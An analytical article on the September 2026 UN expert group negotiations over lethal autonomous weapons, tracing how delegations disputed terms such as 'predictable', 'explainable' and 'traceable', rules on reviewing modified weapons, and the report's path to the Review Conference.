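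Delegations agreed more on realistic testing than on the four terms. The ICRC proposed simulations that represent the expected surroundings as far as feasible, and Singapore, Belgium and Panama supported the proposal. By the next afternoon even Russia was proposing text that included "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments". A duty to test in such conditions could give a commander much of what the word "predictable" was meant to secure, provided the results reach the commander.

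### What counts as a change

The draft also called for a new legal review when a modification to an approved weapon has a "substantial impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. New Zealand noticed that this is circular, because it may take a review to find out whether an impact is substantial. A state that skips the review may therefore never learn that it needed one. American policy on retrained weapons has a similar weakness.

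New Zealand suggested reviewing any modification that "may affect" those functions or effects, or else replacing "substantial" with "material". The United Kingdom preferred "material" because it is more familiar to lawyers who review weapons, and In den Bosch adopted the word the next day. The text is now neater but still circular, because a manufacturer that retrains a tank recogniser can't know whether the change is material until somebody tests the new version.

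The United States had suggested an alternative covering changes that "could" substantially alter the circumstances in which a weapon may lawfully be used. The advantage of this wording is that a state would have to act on a possible problem without first proving that it exists. Retraining a recogniser nearly always creates that possibility. Brazil was interested in the American wording and reminded the group of it on 3 September. By then the United States was saying it could not accept the Chair's version of the paragraph, and Russia wanted to delete the paragraph.

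### The last two days

On the morning of 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he described the new wording as an attempt to bridge the differences by clarifying the concepts. The draft omitted "explainable" and restored "adequately", but "adequately" now qualified "reliable". "Predictable" was now in the second half of the sentence, beside "traceable", with no qualifier. Türkiye had asked for the qualifier mainly because of predictability, so it had to ask again.

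The removal of "explainable" cannot be attributed to a single request. China and Israel had asked for its deletion, India had reservations, and the American alternative omitted it. Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the removal, although most states were by then willing to treat the draft as a package.

That afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete the whole provision, according to the United Nations transcript. It was willing to work with the concepts but expected that to take much more time, and the group had one day left. Israel supported deletion and was particularly concerned about "traceable". Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to keep the remaining terms. Peru warned that it would ask to restore "explainable" if others reopened the compromise. Six more speakers were waiting, but In den Bosch assumed that none of them had "a magic solution"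 and set the provision aside.

The consensus rule gave an advantage to the states that objected to "predictable". A state that wanted the word could block a report that omitted it, but would then lose all the other elements too. Several supporters badly wanted a report because they hoped to turn it into a treaty. States that saw little need for new rules had less to lose from failure.

The provisions that Utrecht's argument relied on were also changing. The British delegate pointed out that the paragraph on incidents had lost its explicit reference to investigation, reporting and appropriate action, so a sentence about logs would have had less related text to support it. The ban on unpredictable effects was still in the draft, but the United States and Russia wanted to change it, and In den Bosch set that aside as well. He had also inserted "as feasible" into a paragraph on exercising human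 judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference and might excuse leaving a weapon unsupervised whenever the fighting became intense.

He had removed one paragraph, which would have had states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. Türkiye, Israel and Russia had asked for its deletion. Others, such as South Korea and France, had wanted a softer verb or an exception for developing countermeasures. Norway had defended the paragraph as a natural complement to legal reviews, since a state that finds a weapon unlawful has no good reason to build it. Without the paragraph, the draft relied more on the commander who decides whether to use a weapon.

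### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement of 128 states the next day, before the text was public. In den Bosch summarised the outcome the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a description of the weapons, prohibitions and other rules based on IHL, a requirement of control and human judgement with measures for exercising it, and provisions on responsibility. He also described measures to reduce risk, which are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

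His summary mentions none of the four disputed concepts. He may simply have left them out, but their absence is consistent with the last two days of talks, when "explainable" had already been removed and the United States and Israel were asking to remove the rest. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

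The requirement that In den Bosch described resembles the December draft more than the August one. It concerns a weapon's effects and whether people can understand them, and it has no separate standard for the software. Commanders may lose little, because somebody still has to work out beforehand what the weapon is likely to do where it will be used. Engineers and investigators would lose more if the four concepts are gone, because a requirement to understand effects does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to make a model behave consistently from one version to the next, or an army to keep the logs that would show what went wrong.

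### The Review Conference

The group recommended that the convention's Review Conference in November endorse the elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue.

States disagreed about what to do next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United Kingdom and China wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. Consensus requires that none of the other parties object.

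A new mandate, whether to negotiate or only to discuss, would give the group a chance to agree on what "predictable" means, for whom and under what conditions. Russia has offered to work on definitions, and Nottingham's delegate has already drafted some.
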